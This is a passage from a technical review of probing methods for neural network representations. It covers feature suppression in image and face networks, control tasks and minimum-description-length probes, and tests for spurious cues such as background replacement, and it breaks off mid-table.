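Hermann and Lampinen also tried weaker matches, in which one feature still determined the label and a second agreed with it in some proportion of the images. If half of all triangles are red, for example, colour is a useful but unreliable clue to shape. The second feature was generally no easier to read than in the untrained network, and often harder. Suppression hardly changed as the match became stronger, until the match reached 90 per cent and the feature became slightly easier to read than before training. A moderate correlation with the label is therefore not enough to make a concept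 readable, at least in these images.

### When an easier feature displaces a more reliable one

The strongest evidence that ease matters comes from an experiment without images, in which Hermann and Lampinen trained small fully connected networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. A network could compute the easy feature with a single weighted sum of the first 16 numbers. The difficult feature was whether two particular numbers among the last 16 differed, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). As with the alternately labelled square described earlier, no linear classifier can compute XOR, so a network needs at least one hidden layer.

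The difficult feature matched the label in a fixed 90 per cent of cases, while the researchers varied the rate for the easy feature between 50 and 100 per cent. To measure how much a network relied on each feature, they tested it on data in which the other feature was useless for predicting the label.

When the easy feature was only weakly predictive, the networks relied on the difficult one. By the time the easy feature matched the label in 80 per cent of cases, the networks relied on it more, although always following the difficult feature would have given 90 per cent accuracy. Using both could not have improved on this. When the two features disagree, the probability that the difficult one is right is

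(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

so the best strategy is to follow the difficult feature every time. The networks gave up accuracy for a feature that was easier to learn.

Decodability changed in the same way. Probes could read the difficult feature reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network relied on it. When it did not, a nonlinear probe with more training data did only slightly better than a linear one, so the network had not just stored the feature in a form that linear probes miss. The easy feature remained fairly readable even when it had no relation to the label. Probes could also recover single input numbers with about 80 per cent accuracy, including numbers from the half that the network was ignoring. The network therefore still carried some of the information needed to compute the difficult feature, but probes could not easily recover the feature itself.

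At the start of training, probes read the easy feature with about 75 per cent accuracy and the difficult one only at chance level. This agrees with the image experiments, in which the feature that was more readable before training also dominated after it. But the networks were trained on only 256 examples, and more data might have helped them learn the difficult feature. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to convolutional networks, because few visual concepts are as clearly easy or difficult as these two functions.

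### Equally useful features can have unequal strength

An easy feature might dominate a layer because the network depends on it more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann removed this difference in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training networks to predict several independent features at once, each through its own output. In nearly all the experiments, the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate on every feature for new inputs.

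To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, they reversed the direction of an ordinary probe. A linear regression predicts the activations from the feature's value, and the score is

R² = 1 − (variance left unexplained) / (total variance of the activations)

Two equally decodable features can explain very different shares of the variance in a network's activations. Suppose one channel is +3 or −3 depending on an easy feature, and another is +1 or −1 depending on a hard one. If both features are balanced and independent, the channels' variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90 per cent of the total variance and the hard one 10 per cent. A linear probe can still read both without error.

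In the first experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, particularly while the network was improving on the hard one. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who relied on this plot could easily conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

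Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Much of the rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. For instance, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These intermediate steps take up variance that a regression on the final feature doesn't count. When they included every pattern of the hard feature's four inputs in the regression, the gap vanished for networks that had learned the hard feature first, but remained large for those that had learned both features together.

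Features present in only 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than those present in half of them. This is partly because a yes-or-no feature with frequency p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. Even if both kinds changed the activations by the same amount, a rare feature would contribute only 36 per cent as much variance as a common one.

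The results for images were less consistent. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object together. In the final pooling layer, networks without shortcut connections represented colour most strongly, as expected, but ResNets represented shape most strongly. Both kinds of network still learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that shortcut connections may favour features that depend on larger areas of the image.

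When the images instead showed three objects, and the tasks were to identify the properties of one and whether the other two matched, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Both also represented simple properties more strongly than matches between objects. Features with more possible values also tended to take up more variance. The bias towards simple features is therefore common but not universal, and it can depend on details of the task that have little to do with the feature itself.

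Concepts can still be decoded despite these biases, because the networks could output every feature. The biases are more likely to matter when a probe has few training images or a strong penalty on its weights. In the two-channel example, a probe needs a weight of 1 to turn the hard feature into an output of +1 or −1, but only 1/3 for the easy feature. A penalty on squared weights is therefore nine times as large for the hard feature. Noise of a given size would also obscure the hard feature more.

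### Pose, age and accessories in face networks

Networks that identify people provide a more natural test of suppression. Photographs of the same person differ in pose, lighting and expression, so training should make these properties less prominent in the network. Sex is more useful because it helps to tell people apart.

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, examined a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet that had learned only from people's identities. They tested both on IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of 3,531 people. For each layer, they trained a small neural network to estimate how much information the activations carry about identity, age, sex and yaw, which is how far the head is turned to the left or right. They call this estimate expressivity. They also fitted linear probes for yaw in the ResNet-101:

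| Layer | Expressivity of yaw | Probe error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 14-by-14 maps | 1.36 | 11.42 |
| Convolutional, 7-by-7 maps | 1.48 | 8.64 |
| Final pooling | 1.23 | 11.57 |
| Final fully connected | 0.59 | 11.65 |

Yaw was easiest to read from a late convolutional layer and harder to read afterwards. Between the pooling layer and the last layer, expressivity fell by half but the linear probe hardly got worse. The expressivity estimator can detect nonlinear relations, so the last layer may have removed information that the linear probe could not use. Layer size also affects the comparison, because the last layer has 512 numbers and the pooling layer has 2,048.

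During training, yaw became less readable in the final layer. The linear probe's error rose from 9.40 degrees after 25,000 steps to 11.65 after 200,000. The error for age barely changed, from 8.06 years after 50,000 steps to 8.11 after 200,000. In both networks, expressivity at the end of training was highest for age, followed by sex and then yaw. Yaw's expressivity also fell the fastest, as would be expected if training suppresses it.

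The high score for age needs some caution, and the order of the three attributes doesn't show how useful each one is for recognising people. Dhar and colleagues point out that most photographs of each person in IJB-C come from a short period, so recognising the person is enough to tell their age. Another network estimated the age labels from the face, and these were probably the least accurate of the labels. Age also has many possible values, while an attribute with two values, such as sex, can provide at most one bit of information.

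A larger set of attributes gives a more detailed picture. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, trained six ResNet-50 networks to identify people and tested every convolutional layer for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Their probe first reduced each layer to eight numbers chosen to predict the attribute, then applied a classifier with a curved boundary. The table compares the most accurate layer with the same networks after further training on the attributes themselves:

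| Attribute | Best layer (%) | Trained on attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Male | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Wearing a hat | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Blurry photograph | 83.4 | 95.2 |
| Brown hair | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| Wearing a necklace | 62.7 | 86.2 |
| Oval face | 60.4 | 73.7 |

The difference may be exaggerated for rare attributes. The probes were trained on equal numbers of images with and without each attribute, while a network trained on the whole collection could also learn how common the attribute is.

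For most attributes, accuracy rose over the first few layers and then levelled off or kept rising slowly. It fell with depth for pale skin, blur and a few other attributes that often differ between photographs of the same person. The pale skin label can differ in this way because it partly reflects how bright the photograph is. Diniz and Schwartz interpret the decline as a sign that the deeper layers are less sensitive to such differences.

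Eyeglasses and hats fit this pattern less well, because people can take them off. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that many people in the training photographs usually wear the same accessories, which would make them useful for identification. Rombach and colleagues found something similar in FaceNet, another face-recognition network. When they generated different images that matched the same activations, the pose varied more for activations from deeper layers, but glasses remained visible at every layer.

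This could be due to the training data, or to glasses being easy to detect. Neither study compared the trained face networks with untrained ones, so it is unclear whether training strengthened the information about glasses or merely failed to remove it. The evidence that face networks suppress pose and lighting is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why other information remains.

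### Objects that are present but not labelled

An ImageNet photograph has a single class label even if it shows several objects, so a network trained on such labels might suppress the unlabelled objects. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, tested this with photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined each object. They chose images with a primary object, such as a cat or dog, and a secondary one, such as a chair, bench, couch or bed, and balanced the combinations so that a probe could not infer the secondary object from the primary one.

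Eight of the nine networks they tested were vision transformers. Many of these have a CLS token, which is not tied to any patch and collects information about the whole image, usually for the final output. Linear probes can read this token or the tokens at an object's own location. In BLIP, a model that writes captions, the results in the last layer were as follows:

| Where the probe reads | Primary object (%) | Secondary object (%) |
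|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 91 | 66 |
| Average of the object's own tokens | 92 | 81 |

On the secondary task, a linear probe does much worse on the CLS token, which summarises the image, than on the secondary object's own tokens. The task is harder because the probe has to choose among four objects instead of two, but this applies to both kinds of token, so it can't explain the gap. The object's own tokens still contain information about it, but much of that information doesn't reach the CLS token in a form that a linear probe can read.

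A transformer trained only to classify images was the worst at combining the two objects. Probes on its CLS token identified both correctly in 49 per cent of images, but probes at each object's own location identified the primary object with 93 per cent accuracy and the secondary one with 80 per cent. In several models, including this one, the secondary object became harder to decode over the last few layers. This resembles suppression, but it could be an effect of depth alone, because there was no untrained network for comparison.

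CLS accuracy for secondary objects was also higher when BLIP mentioned the object in its caption (96 per cent) than when it did not (79 per cent). Khajuria and colleagues attribute this to the training task, which rewards attention to the objects that captions describe. But objects missing from captions are probably also smaller or partly hidden, which would make them harder to detect in any network.

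The only convolutional network in the comparison was a version of CLIP, which learned to match images with text instead of class labels. Its activations away from an object contained less information about that object than those of the transformer version. Probes on a random location identified the primary object with 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for the transformer. This makes sense because convolution moves information only between neighbouring positions, whereas attention can move it anywhere. In a convolutional classifier, secondary objects may therefore remain decodable from the feature maps but become harder to decode after averaging, though these experiments did not test that directly.

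### Position and size can become easier to read

Hermann and Lampinen point out that earlier studies had decoded "category-orthogonal" features, such as an object's position and apparent size, from networks trained on natural images. An object's category doesn't depend on these features, so a classifier would gradually lose information about them if networks suppressed everything irrelevant to their task.

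In 2016, neuroscientists showed macaque monkeys 5,760 images of 64 objects, including cars, chairs and faces, with varying position, size and pose. They placed the objects on random photographs so that the background gave no clue to the object. Linear decoders could read all the properties they measured better from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, than from an earlier area called V4. This was true even of position, which people often expect early areas to represent best because it seems simple. In a neural network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, decoders likewise read every property best from the top hidden layer.

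This is compatible with suppression because the two studies made different comparisons. Hermann and Lampinen compared the same layer before and after training, whereas the 2016 study compared early and late stages of a system that had already learned. A property can become easier to read with depth in a trained network and still be less readable in the last layers than it would have been without training.

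How easily a concept can be decoded also depends on the kind of image. To find the position of a chair in a cluttered photograph, a decoder has to separate the chair from its surroundings. A network that classifies chairs has to do much of this separation too, so its later layers can make position easier to decode even without training on position. Each Trifeature image contains only one shape, and colour can be decoded perfectly before training, so training has less room to improve decoding and more room to make it worse.

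Dhar and colleagues found that yaw became easier to decode up to a late convolutional layer and harder to decode afterwards. The network may first make pose explicit while it analyses the face, then reduce the pose information while producing a description that is the same for every photograph of a person. An object classifier may have less need to reduce pose information, but its final averaging also discards much of the information about position.

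The results of other brain studies are mixed. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested how well similarities in shape or category matched patterns of activity in people's visual cortex. The match with shape fell from 18 per cent in the earliest visual area to 10 per cent in a late one, while the match with category rose from −6 to 40 per cent. This is closer to what we would expect from suppression. But the test measures how well a property accounts for the overall arrangement of the activity, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a decodable feature can account for very little of it.

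*Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) reported that the orientation of simple patterns could be decoded throughout the macaque visual system, from the earliest areas to IT. The parts of IT that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects, and neither were the orientation-responsive units in the top layers of deep networks. So a very simple property can remain decodable late in processing, possibly because it has a different role there.

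### The factors in order of evidence

A low score can also result from too few training images or poor labels, which say nothing about the network. Among the properties of the concept and the network's training, the evidence supports the following order:

1. **Relevance to the training task.** Controlled experiments in several networks show that training makes the target easier to read and irrelevant features harder. The decline of pose and blur in face networks agrees with this. Position and size show that irrelevant features don't always become less readable with depth.
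2. **Readability before training.** In both of Hermann and Lampinen's image networks, the order of colour, shape and texture before training predicted which of two equally useful features would win. The evidence comes from only three features in synthetic images, along with the experiment on lists of numbers.
3. **Overlap with the work the task requires.** This is a good explanation for the improvement in position and size, and perhaps for the rise in yaw before its decline. So far it rests on comparing different studies, since none of these experiments varied the overlap directly.
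4. **Complexity, learning order and frequency.** Lampinen and colleagues varied these directly, but measured the strength of a feature instead of its decodability. The order of colour and shape also changed with the architecture and the task.
5. **Prominence in the scene.** Secondary objects and those missing from captions are harder to read from a transformer's summary token. Their size and visibility could account for part of this, and there is little direct evidence for convolutional classifiers.

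## Whether a high score shows the intended concept

A probe that scores well on unseen images has found information in the layer that predicts the concept label, but that information may not represent the concept. If a layer encodes only an animal's species, a flexible probe could still detect stripes by learning that zebras and tigers have them. The probe would then have learned the task itself rather than read the concept from the layer. A probe can also learn a correlated cue, such as pasture for "horse", and hardly respond to the animal.

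These two problems need different checks. Most checks for whether a probe has learned the task itself come from research on language models, while some of the clearest evidence on correlated cues comes from image classifiers.

### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn without help from the property it is supposed to detect. The language model ELMo turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and they trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from these numbers, with 45 possible tags. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and using that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence.

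The control labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so memorising pays off at test time too. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

On ELMo's first layer, three probes with almost the same accuracy had very different selectivity:

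| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its score of 97.3 per cent is weak evidence that the layer separates nouns from verbs. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a penalty on large weights made probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

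Selectivity can also change how researchers interpret a comparison between layers. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they also did better on the control task with the first layer (71.2 against 65.2 per cent). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can recognise individual words more easily in the first layer and use them to guess the part of speech. The higher accuracy may therefore not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

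The same numbers show a weakness of the method. The probe was identical in both layers, so its control accuracy must depend partly on the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after finding that one of its probes scored 74 per cent on control labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, this was the worst probe in the paper, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. High control accuracy can come from a probe that memorises well or from a representation that makes words easy to tell apart.

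### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Accuracy measures how well a probe does at the end of training, but not how hard that performance was to reach. Voita and Titov (2020) measure both together in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels in a simple way, she needs few bits.

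In the version that is easiest to use, called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without compression. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

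where the sum runs over all later labels and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. Each term in the sum is the surprise that Xu and colleagues use to define usable information.

Suppose Alice has 100 images, half of them striped, and sends their labels in blocks of 20, 20 and 60. The first block takes 20 bits. On one layer, a probe trained on 20 images gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and a probe trained on 40 gives it 0.9. The later blocks then take 6.4 and 9.1 bits, for a total of about 36. On another layer, the probe trained on 20 images gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6, but the one trained on 40 also reaches 0.9, and the total is about 44 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the stripes were harder to learn from the second layer.

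Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's control task. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real parts of speech (93.7 per cent). But the random labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones only 173,000. Accuracy wrongly favoured the control task in eight of ten versions of the probe, while description length favoured the real task in all ten.

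They also tested a variational code, whose length includes the bits Alice needs to send the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take few bits, and training removes hidden units that save fewer bits than their weights take to send. The probes for real labels ended up with 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, compared with 137 to 481 for the control labels.

A short description shows that the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, whatever causes it. If pasture is easy to detect and nearly always appears with horses, a probe that detects pasture will give a short description of the "horse" labels.

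### The untrained network as a baseline

A probe can also score well because almost any network with the same architecture would preserve the information. Hewitt and Liang tested this by giving ELMo's word representations to a layer with untrained weights. A linear probe on that layer's output identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, almost as high as on ELMo's trained second layer. But the probe on the untrained layer did much better at the control task than the probe on the trained layer, so it probably relied more on recognising words.

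Voita and Titov found that accuracy tends to understate the difference between trained and untrained networks. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7 per cent with random weights, but the online code was about 50 per cent longer with random weights. Both experiments kept the trained word representations at the bottom of the network, so the random-weight baseline was stronger than a fully untrained network would be.

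Probe scores from a trained image network need to be compared with scores from the same network before training. In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, linear probes could already read colour perfectly, so a perfect colour score after training would not show what the network had learned. If the scores are equal before and after training, the trained layer may still contain the concept, but the network did not need training for that probe to read it.

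### Whether probes should be simple

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a label T. Any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

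Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, so it brings the bound closer to the true value. They conclude from this that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex, and that extracting information from a representation is no different from learning the task.

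They also object to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language involves remembering many words. They point out that the best possible "probe" on the control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. It returns the tag each word had in the training data and assigns the most common tag to new words.

The two sides interpret the same mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their more flexible probe often labelled names such as "Systems" as plural because they end in -s. They suspect that it combined two separate signals, one for names and one for plurals, into a distinction that ELMo's representations may not encode. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the flexible probe made fewer mistakes overall, so it more accurately shows what information the representations contain.

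If every sentence produces a different representation, the sentence can be recovered from its representation, so both contain the same information about grammar. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument implies a perfect probe would then reveal something about language but nothing about the network. They therefore recommend studying how easily information can be extracted, and mention Xu and colleagues' usable information as a possible way to define this.

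A linear probe is a sensible way to find out what later layers could easily use because, like each channel of the next layer, it starts from a weighted sum. Researchers need the strongest probe they can train to find out whether a layer has lost information about a concept. A stronger probe also needs stricter controls, since it has more ways to work out the label from something other than the concept.

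### Which controls work for images

The comparison with an untrained network can be used for images without changes. Description length can be used too, but typical concept collections are small. Voita and Titov had 950,000 labelled words, so their first block of 0.1 per cent contained 950 labels. With 100 labelled images, the blocks have to be much larger fractions of the data, and the result will depend more on which images come first. The online code is probably safer than the variational code, since Voita and Titov cite an earlier study of image collections in which the variational code compressed poorly.

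Control tasks are harder to transfer to images. Hewitt and Liang's version works because the same words appear in both training and test sentences, but photographs do not recur in this way. If every image gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new images, however much it has memorised.

Researchers who probe vision-language models, which process both images and text, often use random labels of this kind. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffled the labels for object recognition, counting and spatial tasks, and took the poor accuracy that resulted as support for its probes. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that probes for random yes-or-no labels reached at most 53 per cent across all layers of three models, while probes for whether the model had received the real image reached 99 per cent. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark one fixed random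 answer. These tests can catch mistakes such as testing a probe on its own training data, but even an extremely flexible probe would pass them.

A closer equivalent would be to assign random labels to groups that occur in both training and test images. In the bird photographs with labelled attributes, researchers could assign each of the 200 species a random yes or no. If a probe predicts these labels almost as well as it predicts "hooked bill", it may be recognising species and remembering which ones have hooked bills.

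*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks along these lines. It probes a language model's internal states at successive positions in the model's reasoning. Because the target label is more common at some positions than at others, a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One of the paper's controls gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves the position as predictive as before but removes any other link between state and label.

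Shuffling within groups would also test for a known cue in images. Suppose there are 100 pasture scenes, 80 of them with horses, and 100 street scenes, 20 of them with horses. A probe that detects only pasture is right 80 per cent of the time. Shuffling the labels across all 200 images reduces its accuracy to about 50 per cent, so it appears to have a selectivity of 30 points. Shuffling the labels separately within the pasture and street scenes leaves its accuracy at about 80 per cent, which shows that the probe detects only the scene.

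*Excess Separability* (2026), which probes language models for signs that they have seen test questions before, requires a different baseline, the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two groups of examples. For images, this could be a classifier that receives only average colours or only the background. Like shuffling within groups, this baseline can rule out only the cues that researchers have thought of.

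### Detecting horses without seeing one

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a way to test for cues without naming them in advance. They used the set-up described earlier, with 148 Broden objects and a late layer of ResNet-50. For "horse", the steps were:

1. Train an ordinary logistic-regression probe to tell the 50 horse images from the 50 others.
2. Run this probe on a further supply of images that, according to their labels, contain no horse.
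3. Collect the images in which the probe wrongly detects a horse, and stop when there are 50.
4. Train a new probe from scratch, with these 50 false positives labelled "horse" and the 50 original negatives labelled "not horse".
5. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which really do contain horses.

The probe trained on false positives has never received an image of a horse, so it can learn only what the false positives have in common, which might be grass, fences or other large animals. The false positives that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues printed typically showed roads and buildings for "car", sky for "building" and other animals for "dog".

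Averaged over all 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right in 81 per cent of cases and the false-positive probes in 74 per cent. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the false-positive probes achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' improvement over chance, despite being trained without examples of the concept. An accuracy of about 74 per cent therefore can't show that a probe has learned the intended concept.

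The two vectors for each concept were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the similarity between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often share a room, was 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated cues. They then removed the shared part from each ordinary vector:

v_new = v − (v · f)f

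where v is the ordinary vector and f the false-positive vector, both of length 1. For "car", they generated images that strongly matched each vector. The images for the ordinary vector seemed to contain vegetation and pieces of road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction.

The experiment shows convincingly that a probe can score well without examples of the concept, but the similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret. The false positives were images that scored highly along the ordinary probe's vector, so a new probe that separates them from ordinary negatives will tend to point in a similar direction, whatever the vector represents. Both probes also used the same negatives, which makes their vectors more alike.

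False positives can also share parts with the concept. A cow has legs, hooves and a long face, so a probe that learns these features from cows has learned something about what horses look like. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues would still call the features spurious, because they define a spurious feature as one that predicts the concept without being necessary for it. But a probe that confuses horses with cows has a different fault from one that detects pasture. Some false positives may also be horses that are unlabelled in Broden. One could separate these cases by selecting the images by hand, for instance by training one probe on empty pastures and another on cows indoors.

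### How the test images can raise a score

A correlated cue need not come from anything the network learned about the concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show this with a network that classifies skin lesions. They added an artificial mark that looks like the edge of a microscope lens to test images. The mark did not appear in the training images.

They then prepared nine sets of test images in which the mark appeared in more and more of the melanoma pictures, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the network stayed the same, the linear probe's score for the mark in the last two layers rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent of the total score for all the concepts and classes they measured. As the correlation grows, a probe can increasingly predict the mark from the network's evidence for melanoma.

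Rane and colleagues used simulated images, where they knew which concepts had no effect on the network. The linear probe's score for these concepts was 8 to 12 times as high when they had a correlation of 0.6 with a relevant concept as when they were uncorrelated. Researchers can prevent this by balancing the probe images, as Hermann and Lampinen did for shape, texture and colour, but only for the properties they balance. With photographs, they can rarely balance everything that might matter.

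### Replacing the background

If a probe detects horses by the pasture around them, it should fail on a horse at the beach. Such photographs are rare, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used Broden's masks to keep the object in each test image and replaced the rest with a random picture that did not contain the concept. They call a probe's score on these images hard accuracy.

They compared several kinds of probe, including one trained on masks. At each of the 49 positions in the layer's maps, the mask-trained probe computes a weighted sum of the channels and predicts whether the object is there. It resembles Net2Vec, but uses the activations themselves and a standard logistic loss. The table gives averages over five repetitions, separate from the false-positive experiment:

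| Probe | Original images (%) | Replaced backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8 | 57.1 |
| Difference of means | 80.4 | 53.5 |
| Mask-trained | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 72.8 | 60.7 |

The ordinary logistic-regression probe fell 28 points, to only 5 above chance. The pooled mask-trained probe scored 10 points lower than the ordinary probe on the original images but nearly 6 points higher on the altered ones. A probe that scores higher on ordinary photographs can therefore be worse at finding the object when its surroundings change.

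More training images helped the logistic-regression and mask-trained probes on both kinds of test, but did not help the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horse images contain pasture, the one without it barely changes the average, which keeps almost all of the pasture signal. Logistic regression can give that image more weight, because misclassifying it produces a large loss.

Background cues may not account for the whole 28-point loss, because the network may also recognise the horse less well in the altered images. The cut-out may have hard edges, be the wrong size for its new surroundings or be lit from the wrong direction, and ResNet-50 never trained on such pictures. In a late layer, each position also combines information from a large part of the image, so a new background can change the activations at the horse's own position.

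The probe's fixed threshold could exaggerate the loss further. Suppose that horse images normally score 2 points above the threshold and other images 2 points below it. If pasting lowers the score of every horse image by 3 points, all of them fall below the threshold, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. Yet every horse image still scores higher than every image without a horse, so the AUC is 100 per cent. A shift of this kind is plausible because negative images have no object to cut out, so pasting probably affects them differently.

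The mask-trained probes got about 60 per cent of the altered images right, so pasting did not destroy all the information about the objects, and the ordinary probes failed to use some of what remained. But the pooled mask-trained probe also lost 12 points, and it is unclear how much a better probe could have recovered. The ordinary probe's loss is therefore strong evidence that it depends on the surroundings, but a poor estimate of how much it depends on them.

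Pasting each horse into a different pasture would better separate the effect of pasting from the effect of removing the pasture. The cut-outs would look about as artificial as before, but the usual cue would remain. If accuracy stayed near 83 per cent with new pastures and fell only with random backgrounds, the missing cue would explain the loss. If it fell just as far with new pastures, the pasting would explain it. Training a new probe on altered images would also show how much information about the object the layer retains.

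### Where the evidence lies

A linear probe's output is a sum, so one can trace it back to positions in the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculate the contribution of position p as

φ_p = b/49 + Σ_c v_c,p z_c,p

where z is the activation of channel c at that position, v is its weight and b is the probe's offset, divided equally among the 49 positions. The contributions add up exactly to the probe's output before it becomes a probability. Their segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that lies inside the object's mask. If four positions contribute 3, 1, 2 and −4, and the object covers the first two, the score is (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.67.

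The scores were low for every probe. For the ordinary probe, 16 per cent of the positive evidence lay on the object, compared with 19 per cent after pooling and 23 per cent for the mask-trained probe. But these figures need to be compared with the share of the image that the object fills. If an object fills a tenth of the image, evidence spread evenly would score 10 per cent, so the same score can be good for a small object such as a cup and poor for a large one such as a building.

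The maps of these contributions also differed between probes. For "car", the ordinary probe responded mostly to the lower part of the vehicle, including the wheels and the road beneath them, while the mask-trained probe responded more to shiny metal across the whole body. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that mask-trained probes tend to respond to textures more than to the features that best distinguish an object. A probe can therefore rely on evidence inside the mask and still fail to capture much of what people mean by "car".

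The location of evidence is an imperfect guide to its source, because each position in a late layer draws on a wide area of the image. Evidence at a position inside the horse's outline may partly reflect the grass around it, and evidence just outside the outline may come from the horse.

### How a vector responds to image changes

A further test changes the image in ways that leave the concept in place, such as mirroring it or removing its colour. A good probe's output should hardly change. If Δz is the resulting change in activations and v is the concept vector with length 1, the robustness score of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues is

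R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The score is 1 if the activations change only perpendicular to the concept vector, and 0 if they change only along it. The ordinary probe scored 0.989 for mirroring, 0.982 for removing colour, 0.978 for added noise and 0.938 for replacing the background. The mask-trained probe scored at least 0.986 on all four.

Scores this close to 1 mean little by themselves. In a space with 100,352 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given change, so it would score about 0.997, higher than any of these probes. A random direction is more useful as a baseline for how far the activations move. Replacing the background moves them about 25 times as far along the ordinary concept vector as along a random direction, which agrees with the fall in hard accuracy.

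None of these measures is enough alone. A random vector passes the robustness test but fails on accuracy, and a vector that follows the background does the reverse. Combining several of them with ordinary accuracy makes it much harder for a misdirected probe to score well.

### What a low score can mean

A low score has at least four possible explanations. The layer may lack information about the concept or encode it in a form the probe can't read, there may be too few labelled images, or the probe may be poorly suited to the concept. *Excess Separability* summarises the general view that a negative result is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

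Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain how a linear probe can miss a concept that a layer encodes clearly. They imagine a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Training makes the four classes linearly readable in the last layers, but nothing requires a single weighted sum to separate the striped animals from the plain ones. A layer with two channels might produce these activations:

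| Animal | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Zebra | −1 | −1 | yes |
| Lion | 1 | −1 | no |
| Cow | −1 | 1 | no |

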